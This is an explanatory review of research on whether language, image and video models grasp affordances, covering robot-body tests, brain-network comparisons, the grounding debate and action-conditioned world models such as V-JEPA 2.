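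The models came fairly close to people when naming a scene or its contents. Their scores on affordances were 0.18 higher on average than on the other tasks. Better instructions brought the models closer to people on emotions and on what a place would sound or smell like, but not on affordances. Newer models were not reliably better at affordances, though the estimated trend was towards improvement and narrowly missed statistical significance. The 18 models included GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

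A high score doesn't always mean a model was wrong. If people suggest the chairs in a cathedral as something to sit on and a model suggests the altar steps, the score goes up, even though anyone could sit on the steps. The models wrote about four times as much as people, but they did so across all the tasks, so the extra length cannot explain why affordances were harder.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the models did poorly because they misread the layout in the photographs. They replaced the photographs with written descriptions that gave positions and distances, such as an altar 25 metres away and up two shallow steps. The average score of six models on the walking and sitting tasks worsened from 0.16 to 0.22 (lower is better). People who read the same descriptions scored 0.11, so the text contained most of what a person needed. Telling the models that they were standing at the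 camera's position helped a little, mainly with sitting.

Captions might explain part of the difficulty. People rarely mention what is obvious to others, and where one can walk or sit is usually obvious. Rosenberg and colleagues compared two collections of about 12 million captions each with instructions from the website WikiHow. Words connected with affordances were only slightly underrepresented in the captions, and phrases about space, such as a path through a forest, were more common there than in the instructions. But captions very seldom address a reader as "you", so they mention a path without saying that the reader can take it. The researchers doubt that this is the only cause, and they didn't test it by retraining a model on captions with more of this language.

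### Six robots and a humanoid

Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, varied the body that the models had to judge. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, their companies' latest public models in September 2025. Each model received images of everyday objects and a short description of a robot, and listed what the robot could do with each object.

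The six robots were variations on a small machine that moved about on the floor, each with one effector for scooping, pushing, picking, lifting, cutting or collecting. The scooping robot, for example, was a cylinder 0.3 m across and 0.5 m high that could scoop up objects lighter than 1 kg and no wider than itself. For comparison, the researchers also described a humanoid robot with two arms, two legs and the same capabilities as a human. Real robots filmed 14 of the 100 objects, and the other 86 appeared in artificial images and videos. People labelled which actions each object allowed.

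The researchers scored the lists with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of correct entries, FP the number of wrong entries and FN the number of labelled objects that the model left out. If six objects can be pushed and a model lists three of them plus one that can't, F1 is (2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 1 + 3) = 0.6.

For the humanoid, mean scores were 0.53 for Claude, 0.51 for GPT-5 and 0.36 for Gemini. Gemini did best on the six specialised robots, with a mean of 0.5, so at least one model scored higher for unfamiliar bodies than for a human-like one. Scores varied a good deal by action.

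| Action | Humanoid | Specialised robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | best of the three labelled actions | much worse than for the humanoid in Claude's case |
| Push | poor for all three models | clearly better |
| Lift | GPT-5 and Gemini often gave other human actions instead | poor, with objects on the floor wrongly included by Claude and GPT-5 |
| Scoop | not labelled | among the best |
| Collect | not labelled | few irrelevant actions |
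| Cut | not labelled | poor, with unsuitable materials included |

Much of the humanoid's low score comes from actions that its labels left out. The labels covered only pushing, picking and lifting, but the models also suggested throwing a tennis ball or squeezing a stuffed toy, which a robot with human capabilities could do. A program compared the model's words with the labels and counted two words as a match if their similarity in meaning was above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. "Throw" matched none of the labels, so it earned no credit, and if the model did not also list the ball as something to push, the ball counted as missed. Jess Jones and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest having people check each answer instead.

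The labels also make the better results for pushing harder to interpret. The pushing robot's description contains the word "push", whereas the humanoid's description names no action. A model could therefore do better on the pushing robot by repeating that word from its instructions, without inferring anything from the robot's shape. Naming the same three actions in the humanoid's description would have made the comparison fairer.

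For most of the specialised robots, the models left out many objects but wrongly included few. Jess Jones and colleagues describe this as a conservative bias that is good for safety but could leave a robot's abilities unused. But a model may leave an object off a list without having judged that the robot can't use it. The labellers counted 92 of the 100 objects as pushable, and a model asked what a robot could do in a room might mention only the most obvious ones. Asking about one object and one action at a time would show which omitted objects the model actually judged unusable.

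Lifting is the most interesting failure because the robot can't lift things the way people do. According to its description, it can lift objects vertically "as long as I can get underneath them". A person can pick a cup up off the floor, but a robot half a metre tall can't get under it. Claude and GPT-5 listed such objects anyway. They may have relied on what a person can lift, or they may have failed to work out where the objects were relative to the robot, which is how Jess Jones and colleagues explain it. The scores are not very informative, because the labellers counted only one object as liftable by this robot, compared with 93 for the humanoid. A model that listed that object correctly and four others wrongly would score only 0.33.

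The errors with cutting do not seem to reflect human habits. The description limited the robot to cutting paper, plastic and wood, but the models also listed golf balls, screwdrivers and paint pots, which people seldom cut. Jess Jones and colleagues suggest that the models understand materials poorly. Some answers may instead have been overly literal, since golf balls have plastic covers and many screwdrivers have plastic handles.

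A cleaner test would change one measurement at a time. If the scooping robot shrank from 0.3 m to 0.2 m across, only objects between those widths should drop off the list. Repainting the robot could serve as the control.

### How human categories reach a model without a body

People's bodies affect what they do, and therefore what they write. They sit on sofas and throw balls, so "sit" occurs near "sofa" much more often than near "hammer". If a network learns these patterns and then answers questions about which objects can be sat on and which can be thrown, the boundary between the two groups will fall near human size because the writers were human. Feng and colleagues describe this as a human "prism" in the training text.

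Photographs and their captions can transmit human categories in the same way. Jess Jones and colleagues found higher scores for food, litter and sports equipment than for construction materials, and they attribute this to the many training images of people handling food and sports equipment. The models might instead have had more trouble recognising the construction materials. Asking them to name each object first would help separate the two explanations.

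If this account is right, a network trained on text by cat-sized writers would place the boundary lower. No such text exists, but researchers could simulate agents of two sizes, have them record what they do in the same rooms, and train one network on each set of records. If the boundary moved with the agents' size, that would be strong evidence that the networks inherited it from the agents, since neither network would have had a body.

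Inheritance also explains how a model can have a human boundary and still describe human affordances badly. Many people write that they sat on a sofa, but few explain how they got past the coffee table. Text can therefore transmit the category of things to sit on while leaving out much of the bodily knowledge needed to use them. This fits the captions that Rosenberg and colleagues examined and the low agreement that Xu and colleagues found on scales about parts of the body.

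ChatGPT and similar models were also trained on their own answers in a later stage, and that training isn't passive. Developers often use people's ratings in that stage, which could strengthen human categories. BERT and GPT-2 had no such stage and were also smaller, so either difference could explain why they showed no boundary in Feng and colleagues' study. GPT-3's results on the story of Erik's shirt show that prediction alone can give a model some sensitivity to human affordances, but they don't show how much of GPT-4's boundary came from the later stage.

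Describing another body to a model adds a few sentences to its input but doesn't change its weights. The model keeps whatever links it learned from human text between "lift" and objects on the floor, and has to use the description to override them. This is easy when the description names the action, as with pushing. With the lifting robot, the model has to combine the robot's height with the position of an object in a picture to work out that the usual answer is wrong. On this account, a more capable model could still do so every time.

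People also shift only partially when they imagine another body. In Feng and colleagues' study, a sentence and a drawing were enough to move participants' boundary when they imagined being a cat, but the elephant instructions had a weaker effect. It isn't yet clear that people would do better than the models if given the same brief descriptions of robots. Jess Jones and colleagues could not measure this because they used human judgement as the standard of correctness.

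### Whether this counts as understanding

Chemero, the philosopher who defined affordances as relations between animals and their surroundings, argued in a short 2023 article that language models differ from human cognition because they are not embodied. He holds that a science of cognition has to study people as living, social animals in a material world, and that language models cannot replace such a science. On this view, a model could answer every question about sofas correctly and still lack what makes sitting down matter to a tired person.

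*Language writ large* makes the narrower objection that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, whereas people can connect words to things because they can see and handle them. It attributes some of the coherence of the models' answers to constraints within language itself that become apparent in very large amounts of text. A model could then use "sofa" correctly in every sentence without being able to pick one out in a furniture shop. The objection applies less well to a vision-language model, which can identify a sofa, though it has never sat on one.

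The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that there could in principle be pure thinkers, beings that think without any capacity to sense. If so, a language model's lack of senses doesn't by itself show that it cannot think or understand. Chalmers does not claim that current models understand, and he accepts that a being without senses would be limited in what it could think about.

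Such a limit likely applies to affordances. A pure thinker might reason about numbers as well as anyone, but it has no body for a sofa to support. Chalmers could accept this and still argue that a model might think about what sofas afford people, much as a person can think about what a pond affords a water bug.

No test score can settle the disagreement between Chemero and Chalmers, because they don't disagree about what a model will answer. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes a more testable question: do models with and without grounding differ measurably, especially on concepts where grounding ought to matter? The paper argues that a lack of grounding doesn't automatically rule out a language model as a model of the mind, because researchers still disagree about how much human meaning depends on the senses. If they find no measurable differences, there is little reason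 to insist on grounding for those purposes.

Rosenberg and colleagues found a difference between people and models where this approach would lead us to expect one, but people differ from models in many ways besides having bodies. A better comparison would take two copies of one model and train one on a robot's own attempts to lift things and the other on recordings of another robot of the same design making the same attempts. If both copies then judged objects on the floor equally well, what models lack would be data about that body, not the experience of acting with it.

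## Image-trained networks and the ways people can move through a scene

A language model can learn human categories from what people write about their bodies. A network trained only to name what is in photographs has less information, because its labels are words such as "lake" and "corridor", which don't mention that people swim in lakes and walk along corridors. If the network still grouped lakes with swimming pools, and corridors with forest paths, it would have learned those groupings largely from the pictures.

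Clemens Bartnik, Iris Groen and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam looked for such groupings in people's judgements, their brains and a range of networks. *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (2025) presents the main results and follows several shorter reports on the same project.

### Six ways of moving

*Humans and CNNs see differently* (Bartnik and Groen, 2023) describes 231 eye-level photographs, divided equally among indoor, natural and built-up outdoor scenes. None had prominent objects, people or animals. This was a sensible precaution, because a network shown a rowing boat could have seemed to judge whether the scene allowed boating when it was only recognising the boat.

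The researchers asked 152 people online about five aspects of the scenes: the possible actions (walking, cycling, driving, swimming, boating and climbing), the objects, the materials, the kind of place, and global properties. About 22 people judged each photograph on each aspect. The action judgments gave every scene a profile of six proportions, such as the share of people who considered it walkable. These profiles varied mainly along three dimensions, which separated out scenes for swimming and boating, scenes for cycling and driving, and scenes for climbing.

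### Comparing distances instead of responses

A profile of six proportions, a brain scan and a network's activity have no units in common, so researchers can't compare them number by number. Instead, they use representational similarity analysis. They measure how differently each system responds to the two pictures in every possible pair, then check whether the pairs that differ a lot in one system also differ a lot in another.

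In an invented example, a network responds to each of four scenes with only two numbers. The first is higher for scenes that look more like the outdoors, and the second is higher for scenes with water.

| Scene | Walk | Cycle | Drive | Swim | Boat | Climb | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | (0, 2) |
| Lake | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | (4, 2) |
| Corridor | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
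| Forest path | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | (3, 0) |

For people's answers, the distance between two scenes is 1 minus the correlation between their profiles, as in Bartnik and Groen's study. The pool and lake profiles correlate at 0.73, so their distance is 0.27. For the network, straight-line distance is enough. The ranks in brackets order the pairs from closest to most distant.

| Pair | Distance in people's answers | Distance in the network |
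|---|---|---|
| Corridor and path | 0.16 (1) | 3.00 (3) |
| Pool and lake | 0.27 (2) | 4.00 (5) |
| Pool and corridor | 1.05 (3) | 2.00 (1) |
| Pool and path | 1.25 (4) | 3.61 (4) |
| Lake and corridor | 1.27 (5) | 4.47 (6) |
| Lake and path | 1.51 (6) | 2.24 (2) |

The score is the correlation between the two sets of ranks. With n pairs and a difference D between the two ranks of each pair, it is

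1 − 6 ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here the squared differences add up to 34, so the score is 1 − 204/210, or about 0.03. Yet a probe with a cut-off of 1 on the network's second number would separate the two places for swimming from the two for walking without error. Tripling the second number for every scene raises the score to 0.83, although it adds no information to the network.

A low score therefore means that differences in what people can do contribute little to the network's overall pattern of distances, though the network may still encode them. A score can also be low because of noise. If thirty photographs allow walking and nothing else, their profiles are nearly identical, and the order of the distances among them is mostly chance, so no network could match it. Researchers often estimate a noise ceiling, the best score a model could reach, by comparing each participant with the others.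 A low score is more informative when the same network does better on another property of the same photographs.

### Brains, judgements and networks

People's judgements of possible actions were fairly separate from their other judgements. Bartnik and Groen found that distances based on actions had an average correlation of 0.3 with distances based on the other four properties, while those four correlated with one another at 0.61. Bartnik, Vukšić and colleagues (2024) reported in *Unveiling task-dependent action affordance representations* that the other properties together explained only about 20% of the variance in the action judgements.

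The researchers scanned people's brains while showing them 90 of the photographs, with 12 participants at first and 20 by the 2024 report. Participants named possible actions, named objects, or did an unrelated task at the point where they fixed their gaze. The analysis focused on three brain regions that respond selectively to scenes. In the 2023 analysis, possible actions matched the activity of all three regions better than any other property did. The 2025 article reports that the match did not depend on objects, materials, global properties, the kind of place or the participants' task.

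An earlier result complicates that last finding. Bartnik and colleagues reported higher correlations when people named actions or objects than when they did the unrelated task, and called the pattern task-dependent. Both reports could be right if attention strengthens a pattern that is present without it. Groen takes this view in the University of Amsterdam's *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), where she describes the brain as registering possible actions even in people who are not thinking about them.

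Bartnik and Groen first tested three networks trained to name the kind of place in a photograph. A network computes its answer in successive stages, called layers, and the researchers used the best layer of each network. All three still matched the action judgements much less well than the other properties, and they matched global properties best. The 2025 article added networks trained on objects and on a range of other visual tasks, and these also matched judgements of objects better than judgements of actions.

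Networks trained directly on people's action labels came closer to human judgements. So did language embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from text, in this case text centred on affordances. No model matched the judgements fully. *Distinct representation of navigational action affordances in human behavior*, an earlier version of the article, reports that combining visual features with language in a multimodal model gave the best match. Groen adds that networks trained on actions could approximate people's judgements to some extent, but their internal activity still did not match the brain's.

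*Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception* measured affordances differently and found a similar result. People drew the path they would take through each scene, and their paths tended to be similar. The networks' distances between scenes correlated only weakly with differences in the average paths or floor area, slightly better with differences in estimated depth, and far better with differences in the objects present.

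The result does not hold for every task. Bartnik and Groen note that in 2017 Bonner and Epstein linked one of the three scene regions to features in networks trained on places. That study covered only walking indoors. Where a person can walk in a room depends heavily on where the floor is clear, and a network may need the same information about layout to tell a corridor from a kitchen. Telling a lake for boating from a road for cycling also requires other features, so the different range of actions in the two studies probably explains part of the disagreement.

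### Hands and tools

In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) studied objects that people use with their hands, whereas moving through a scene involves the whole body. They scanned 18 people looking at pictures of faces, headless bodies, hands, tools, other objects small enough to hold (such as a glass) and large objects (such as a bed). They matched the tools, other small objects and large objects for shape and orientation, so that a hammer could not stand out merely because it is long and thin.

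On the outer side of the left visual cortex, the area that responded to tools overlapped with the area for hands and completely contained the smaller area for other graspable objects. Large objects produced no significant area there. On the underside of the same hemisphere, no area selective for body parts overlapped with any area selective for objects, so hands and tools were separated there as animate and inanimate.

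The researchers tested three kinds of network. One had learned to recognise objects in photographs, and another to recognise actions in short video clips. The third had learned to tell photographs apart without labels. Each of its units had a position on a simulated sheet of cortex, and the training penalised neighbouring units for responding differently. All three separated body parts from objects, but none grouped things by action. On the simulated sheet, hands overlapped with tools no more than with other graspable objects (0.59 in both cases, where 0.5 means no relation).

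Cortinovis and colleagues also ran a representational similarity analysis using human ratings of how far each thing is typically used to act on something else. The ratings did not significantly match any layer of any network, even the network trained on actions, but they did match the brain region where responses to hands and tools overlap. The noise ceiling in that region was high, between 0.7 and 0.8, so the brain data were reliable.

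The brain region groups effectors, which are things that act on other things, and this is not quite the same as grouping objects by affordance. A hammer is an effector, like a hand, whereas a glass affords grasping but rarely acts on anything. The researchers measured graspability separately and found a smaller effect in the brain. In the networks, the effect was weak and appeared only in the first four layers of the two ordinary ones. Early layers mostly respond to simple features such as edges, so the effect probably came from a difference in appearance that the matching had missed.

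### Reading affordances from the features

Probes indicate that image networks contain more information about what people can do with things than the evidence so far might suggest. In *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models*, Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026) tested six vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on so many images that engineers reuse them for many tasks. They trained a linear probe on each model's activity to mark which part of an object serves which of seven uses. The images came from a collection with 11,800 pictures for training and 14,020 for testing.

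The score was the area where the marked region and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area that the two cover. If a knife blade covers 100 pixels and the probe marks 100 pixels, 80 of them on the blade, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. Models that had ranked higher in earlier tests on three-dimensional shape also scored higher here. This correlation rests on only six models, but Zhang and colleagues also intervened by adding estimates of depth and of the direction each surface faces. Scores rose, especially for two models trained to match pictures with captions. DINOv2, which had learned from images without labels and ranked first for shape, gained little, presumably because its activity already contained most of this information.

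DINOv3, a newer version, represents the shape of an object's parts but groups them more by what the object is. The researchers took its response to a patch of a mug's handle and looked for similar responses elsewhere. In simplified pictures that contained only ring-like shapes, every ring produced a similar response, whatever its material or colour. When the pictures showed complete objects, the similarity nearly vanished for rings that were not part of a cup. A finger fits through a ring of the right size whatever it is attached to, so grouping by what a hand can do should have kept those rings together.

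Image generators also contain information about where people touch objects. Flux, a model that makes or edits pictures from written instructions, computes how strongly each region of the picture depends on each word. When Zhang and colleagues asked it to "add a hand to hold the knife", the word "hold" had the most influence where a hand would touch the knife, even in some cases where the model failed to draw the hand. Maps of this influence predicted where people would touch objects almost as well as methods trained for that purpose with weak supervision. The information comes from people, since the pictures that go with "hold" mostly show human hands.

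These results are compatible with the low scores in Amsterdam. As in the example of the four scenes, a probe can use the few numbers that matter for holding or cutting, while a similarity analysis usually reflects whatever varies most from picture to picture. However, one group studied the parts of hand-held objects and the other studied whole landscapes. Running both analyses on one network with the same 231 photographs would test this explanation directly.

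### A space arranged by use

Siva, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *What Objects Enable, Not What They Are*, come close to such a test with CLIP, a network that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers and learns to give a picture and its caption similar lists. They wanted a robot to judge quickly whether an object is, say, movable. They computed the list for a description of the affordance, z₁, and for a description of its opposite, z₀, and drew a line between the two. For a picture with the list z, its position along the line is

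λ = (z − z₀) · (z₁ − z₀) / |z₁ − z₀|²,

which is 0 at the opposite and 1 at the affordance. The system answers yes if λ is above one half.

Using CLIP without further training, this rule was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. Training on a small set of labelled pictures raised its accuracy to 94% on familiar kinds of object and familiar affordances. The best version of GPT-5.4 in the comparison reached 79%.

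The most informative result came from a version of CLIP in which only the part that handles text could change during training. It was right 96% of the time, and 84% of the time for kinds of object it had not seen in training. Its lists of numbers for the pictures were identical to the original CLIP's, so training had only moved the line along which the system read them, in effect making it a probe. CLIP's response to the pictures already distinguished movable from immovable objects, but the original line, drawn from the descriptions alone, did not capture this distinction.

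Siva and colleagues call the result a functional latent space, meaning that the lists of numbers are arranged by what objects are good for. The arrangement covers only affordances that someone has labelled. On affordances absent from training, the fully trained version's accuracy fell to about 60%, while GPT-5.4 scored over 80%. Sixteen labelled examples of a new affordance were enough to raise accuracy on it from about 70% to over 92%, but training on 128 examples damaged what the system had learned about the others.

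The system also receives a picture but no description of the robot. It must therefore give the same answer about a loaded cart to a forklift and to a robot the size of a shoebox, although only the forklift can move the cart. An engineer could change which objects the system labels as movable by retraining it on labels made for the smaller robot.

### Labels, action and still pictures

It is unclear why affordances have so little effect on how image networks arrange pictures. The explanation with the most direct support is that their training rewards other distinctions. In the Amsterdam study, training with action labels brought networks closer to people's judgements. *Navigational Affordance Cortical Responses Explained by Scene-Parsing Model* proposes that a network explains a brain region better when its task resembles the region's own, and reports that networks trained on places explained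 the scene regions better than networks trained on objects.

Labels that name objects can't fully explain why networks fail to group hands with tools, because Cortinovis and colleagues' simulated sheet learned without labels and still did not group them. However, it was trained to tell photographs apart, which can be done by appearance alone. Labels that name actions did not help in their study either. The researchers suggest that such labels are too broad, since "opening" can apply to a box or to someone's eyes. A better test would use narrower labels, such as "opening with a tool".

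Groen prefers the explanation that people connect what they see with their experience of acting in a physical world, which AI models can't do because they exist only in a computer. Cortinovis and colleagues likewise suggest training networks in simulated bodies that have to grasp and use things. Neither study tested this explanation, since neither compared a network that acts with one that receives the same pictures passively. Most of the people born without hands whom Striem-Amit and colleagues scanned had the usual overlap between hands and tools in the brain, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the explanation. Cortinovis and colleagues allow that the overlap could also come from how often people see hands and tools together.

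The third explanation is that a still photograph contains too little information. Yet the same photographs were enough for the brains of people in the scanner to distinguish possible actions. *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that this distinction emerged within 200 milliseconds, while the networks mainly matched earlier responses to simple visual features. People can hardly explore a scene with their eyes in that time. But these viewers had spent their lives watching scenes change as they moved, and may have learned from this to recognize possible actions in a single photograph.

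One of the scene regions, the occipital place area, responds more strongly to moving scenes than to still ones. *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area* reports that when people watched films of walks through buildings, this region distinguished views with an open doorway from views without one, and walking forwards from walking backwards. Earlier work found that it responds more strongly to films from a walker's viewpoint than to films from the viewpoint of someone crawling or flying. This difference could reflect how people move or simply what they have seen most often.

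Cortinovis and colleagues also trained a network on video clips, but they argue that it treats a clip as a set of still patterns and makes little use of their order, so its results may not count against this explanation. To isolate the effect of movement, researchers could train one network on film from a walker's head camera and another on the same frames in random order, with tasks as similar as possible. If only the first then grouped the Amsterdam photographs by how people can move through them, the earlier networks' failure to do so would be due to training on still pictures rather than an inability to act, since neither of the two new networks would have moved through a scene itself.

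## Video models that learn by watching and are later given actions

Unlike still photographs, film shows how a scene changes from one moment to the next, but a network trained on film causes none of those changes. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, consider this a basic limit. They argue that a living organism's model of the world has to capture and control the sensory consequences of its own actions, because its survival depends on them. Generative AI systems, which produce text, pictures or film, learn passive models that have no such task. An organism can also test its model by intervening in the world, which Pezzulo and colleagues consider essential for genuine understanding.

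Their argument comes from a theory of the brain called active inference. According to *Active inference goes to school*, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and when a prediction is wrong, it revises the prediction or acts to change the input. A person who feels colder than expected, for example, can put on a coat. When a video network predicts the next frame wrongly, training can revise the prediction, but the network can't change the frame.

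The claim has two parts. The first is that a model that has only watched doesn't know what a particular body's actions will do. This is hard to deny, so the useful question is how much action data the model would need to learn it. The second is that a learner can't gain real understanding without intervening itself. "Understanding" is hard to measure, but researchers can test whether learners that act cope better with new situations than learners that watch.

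### Predicting the hidden parts of a film

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, first trained a model on video alone and then added a small amount of robot data. In the first stage, the program cuts each clip into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels across two successive frames, so a clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels gives 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 blocks. The program hides some of the blocks, and a network called the encoder turns the rest into lists of numbers. A second network, the predictor, uses these lists and the positions of the hidden blocks to predict the lists for the hidden blocks.

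The correct lists come from a second copy of the encoder, which receives the whole clip. The penalty grows with the absolute difference between the predicted and correct numbers. If training could adjust both copies to lower the penalty, they could bring it to zero by giving every block the same list, without learning anything. To prevent this, the program sets the second copy's weights to a running average of the first copy's.

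The network in the doorway example had to reconstruct photographs, so it kept whatever changed the most pixels. V-JEPA 2 predicts lists of numbers instead of pixels, so its encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and keep the path of a moving object. But the predictable details aren't always the ones that matter to a body. A drone could use the fluttering of leaves to judge the wind, although a robot arm indoors may be able to ignore it.

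The training data contained 22 million video clips and images, including over a million hours of video. Nearly a third of the training samples came from YouTube tutorials, and a quarter were still images. The rest came from general YouTube videos and two collections of short clips, mostly of people doing things. Assran and colleagues also filtered the general YouTube videos to favour scenes like those in four collections of human activities, so the model had many chances to learn what people do with their hands.

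The order of the frames seems to have helped V-JEPA 2 recognize actions. One test used clips of people handling objects, in which a single frame often doesn't show what the person is doing. A probe on V-JEPA 2 named the action correctly 77% of the time, compared with 51% for a probe on DINOv2, the image network that ranked first for shape. DINOv2 did slightly better at naming objects in photographs. The two networks learned from different data, so movement may not explain the whole difference.

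Another probe used video filmed from a cook's viewpoint to predict what the cook would do one second later. The correct action was among its top five predictions 39.7% of the time, averaged over kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier system. In one clip, the cook went on to wash the sink. The probe ranked that action first, and its other predictions included turning on the water and cleaning the wall, both of which were possible because a tap and a wall were in view. These predictions are close to a list of the scene's affordances for someone with a cook's hands.

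### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

For the second stage, Assran and colleagues used recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm with a two-finger gripper. Each frame came with seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it was open. The researchers treated the change in these numbers from one frame to the next as the action. They froze the encoder and trained a new predictor to predict the encoder's output for the next frame from its output for the current frame, the state of the gripper and the action. The training used less than 62 hours of video, with no labels for the task or for success.

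The new predictor learns something about g in the sensorimotor law S = g(f(M), E), where g describes how the input depends on the gripper's position and the surroundings. An ordinary controller handles f, the step from motor commands to the gripper's position. The training is still passive because people chose every movement in the recordings.

The system, called V-JEPA 2-AC, first acts when it plans. A researcher provides a picture of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup. The program draws 800 candidate movements at random, predicts the result of each, and scores it by how far the predicted list is from the goal picture's list. It then draws new candidates around the best ones. After ten rounds, the arm makes the chosen movement and the program starts again from a new camera frame. If the cup is 20 cm to the right, moving 10 cm in that direction should score better than moving 5 cm.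 The program limits each movement to about 13 cm, so the arm needs at least two movements to reach the cup.

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings and ran each task ten times per laboratory. They compared it with Octo, which was trained to imitate the movements in over a million robot recordings and then those in the collection that the 62 hours came from.

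| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

A third system planned by generating video. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

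Learning mainly from video can therefore produce a system that handles objects in a room it has never seen. But the table doesn't show how much the million hours of video contributed, because Octo differs from V-JEPA 2-AC in too many other ways. Researchers could test this by giving the same 62 hours to a predictor whose encoder has random weights. V-JEPA 2-AC also had help planning pick-and-place tasks. It received pictures of the intermediate stages, including one of the object already in the gripper, so it didn't need to work out that it had to grasp a cup before placing it.

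The weakest result is the most relevant to affordances. The gripper can pick up a cup by putting one finger inside and closing on the rim, but to grasp the box it must first open its fingers wide enough. Whether it can grasp a box depends on the box's width relative to the gripper, just as whether a person can walk through a doorway depends on the doorway's width relative to their shoulders.

The model also had to work out from the picture which way the arm would move when told to go left. The base of the arm was often out of view, which left the direction undetermined, so the researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. YouTube videos could not have taught the model this direction, because it depends on the particular arm and camera.

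Later work has extended this design. *JEPA-WAM* (2026) applies the same kind of prediction to robots that follow written instructions. It also cites V-JEPA 2.1, a direct successor to V-JEPA 2 intended to improve the encoder's description of each part of a picture. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps a V-JEPA encoder frozen but replaces the small set of recordings with a large mixture from many kinds of robot. The paper warns that this makes a direct comparison with V-JEPA 2-AC unfair. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports an analysis that attributes the success of such planning to combining action data with prediction of internal activity instead of pixels.

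### Guessing the actions from the film

Even with only 62 hours of robot video, somebody has to record the gripper's movements. Latent action models try to avoid this by inferring the action from the video itself. One network receives two successive frames, o and o′, and computes a small code z. Another receives o and z and predicts o′. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared error of the prediction. Because z can hold far less information than a frame, the first network can't encode all of o′ and has to condense what changed. In a video game where only the player's character moves, that change is the character's move.

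*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) describes two uses for the codes. They can control a model that generates video, as in Google DeepMind's Genie (2024), where choosing a code determines what happens in the next frame. They can also replace missing action labels, as in LAPA, a later model for robots. A network first learns to predict the codes from video, and a small set of labelled recordings then links the codes to a robot's real commands.

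Most film contains changes that have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose a camera on a shaky stand films a robot arm. The arm's movements contribute a variance of 1 to the differences between frames, and the shaking contributes 4. As with the lighting and the sill, a code of one number does better to record the larger change, because the penalty is then 1, whereas recording the arm would leave a penalty of 4. If someone steadies the stand until the shaking contributes only 0.25, training will lead the code to record the arm. A car passing outside the window can also be recorded instead of the arm if it changes enough of the picture.

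Chuheng Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified model in which both networks compute only weighted sums. The code captures whatever varies most, regardless of the cause. They also simulated disturbances of the same two strengths as in the example. The code captured the agent's actions first when the disturbance was weak, but the disturbance first when it was strong. With the strong disturbance, codes of every size included some of it.

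Labelling a few frames with the recorded actions can reverse this. Suppose that training adds a second penalty, equal to five times the average squared error in predicting the arm's movement from the code, measured only on labelled frames. The total penalty is now 1 + 5 = 6 if the code records the shaking, and still 4 if it records the arm. In the simulations, labels for 1% of the data were enough.

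A code can also omit an action that is too predictable. If a driver always brakes at a red light, the second network can predict the slowing from the first frame, so the code doesn't need to include the braking. Zhang's group recommends more varied recordings because expert demonstrations contain too little variety. This lack of variety is a particular problem for learning affordances, which include all the actions an expert could have taken but didn't.

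The codes can contain information about the body as well as its movement. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, tested LAPA on pairs of robot films that showed the same movement, with the original robot replaced in one film by a simulated robot of another design. They computed a code from a first frame showing the original robot and a second frame showing the replacement. They then had the other network predict the next frame from the original first frame and this code. The prediction looked like the frame with the replacement, whereas a code containing only the movement should have produced the original robot one step later. The squared error was about five times that of ordinary use when measured against the original robot's next frame, but only about one and a half times when measured against the replacement's.

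Lee and colleagues also examined several remedies. One trains the model on pairs of videos showing the same movement with different backgrounds or from different viewpoints, and requires the code from one to predict the other. Another adds recorded actions, or estimates of how each point in the picture moves. A third starts from an image network that responds less to the background. In a small grid world with one row of random pixels, the standard model encoded more of the randomness as the pixels became brighter, while models with either of the first two remedies did not. Paired videos and recorded actions both give the model information about which changes the agent caused.

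Which changes count as noise depends on whose actions the code is meant to capture. Lee and colleagues note that codes learned from first-person film tend to record the camera's movement instead of physical changes to objects, and they treat this as an error. It is an error for an arm bolted to a table, but for a walking robot the camera's movement shows the result of each step, and the filmed person's hands are the distraction. Similarly, the passing car is noise for the arm but not for the car's driver. The same film would need different codes for different bodies, and the film alone can't determine which body's code to learn.

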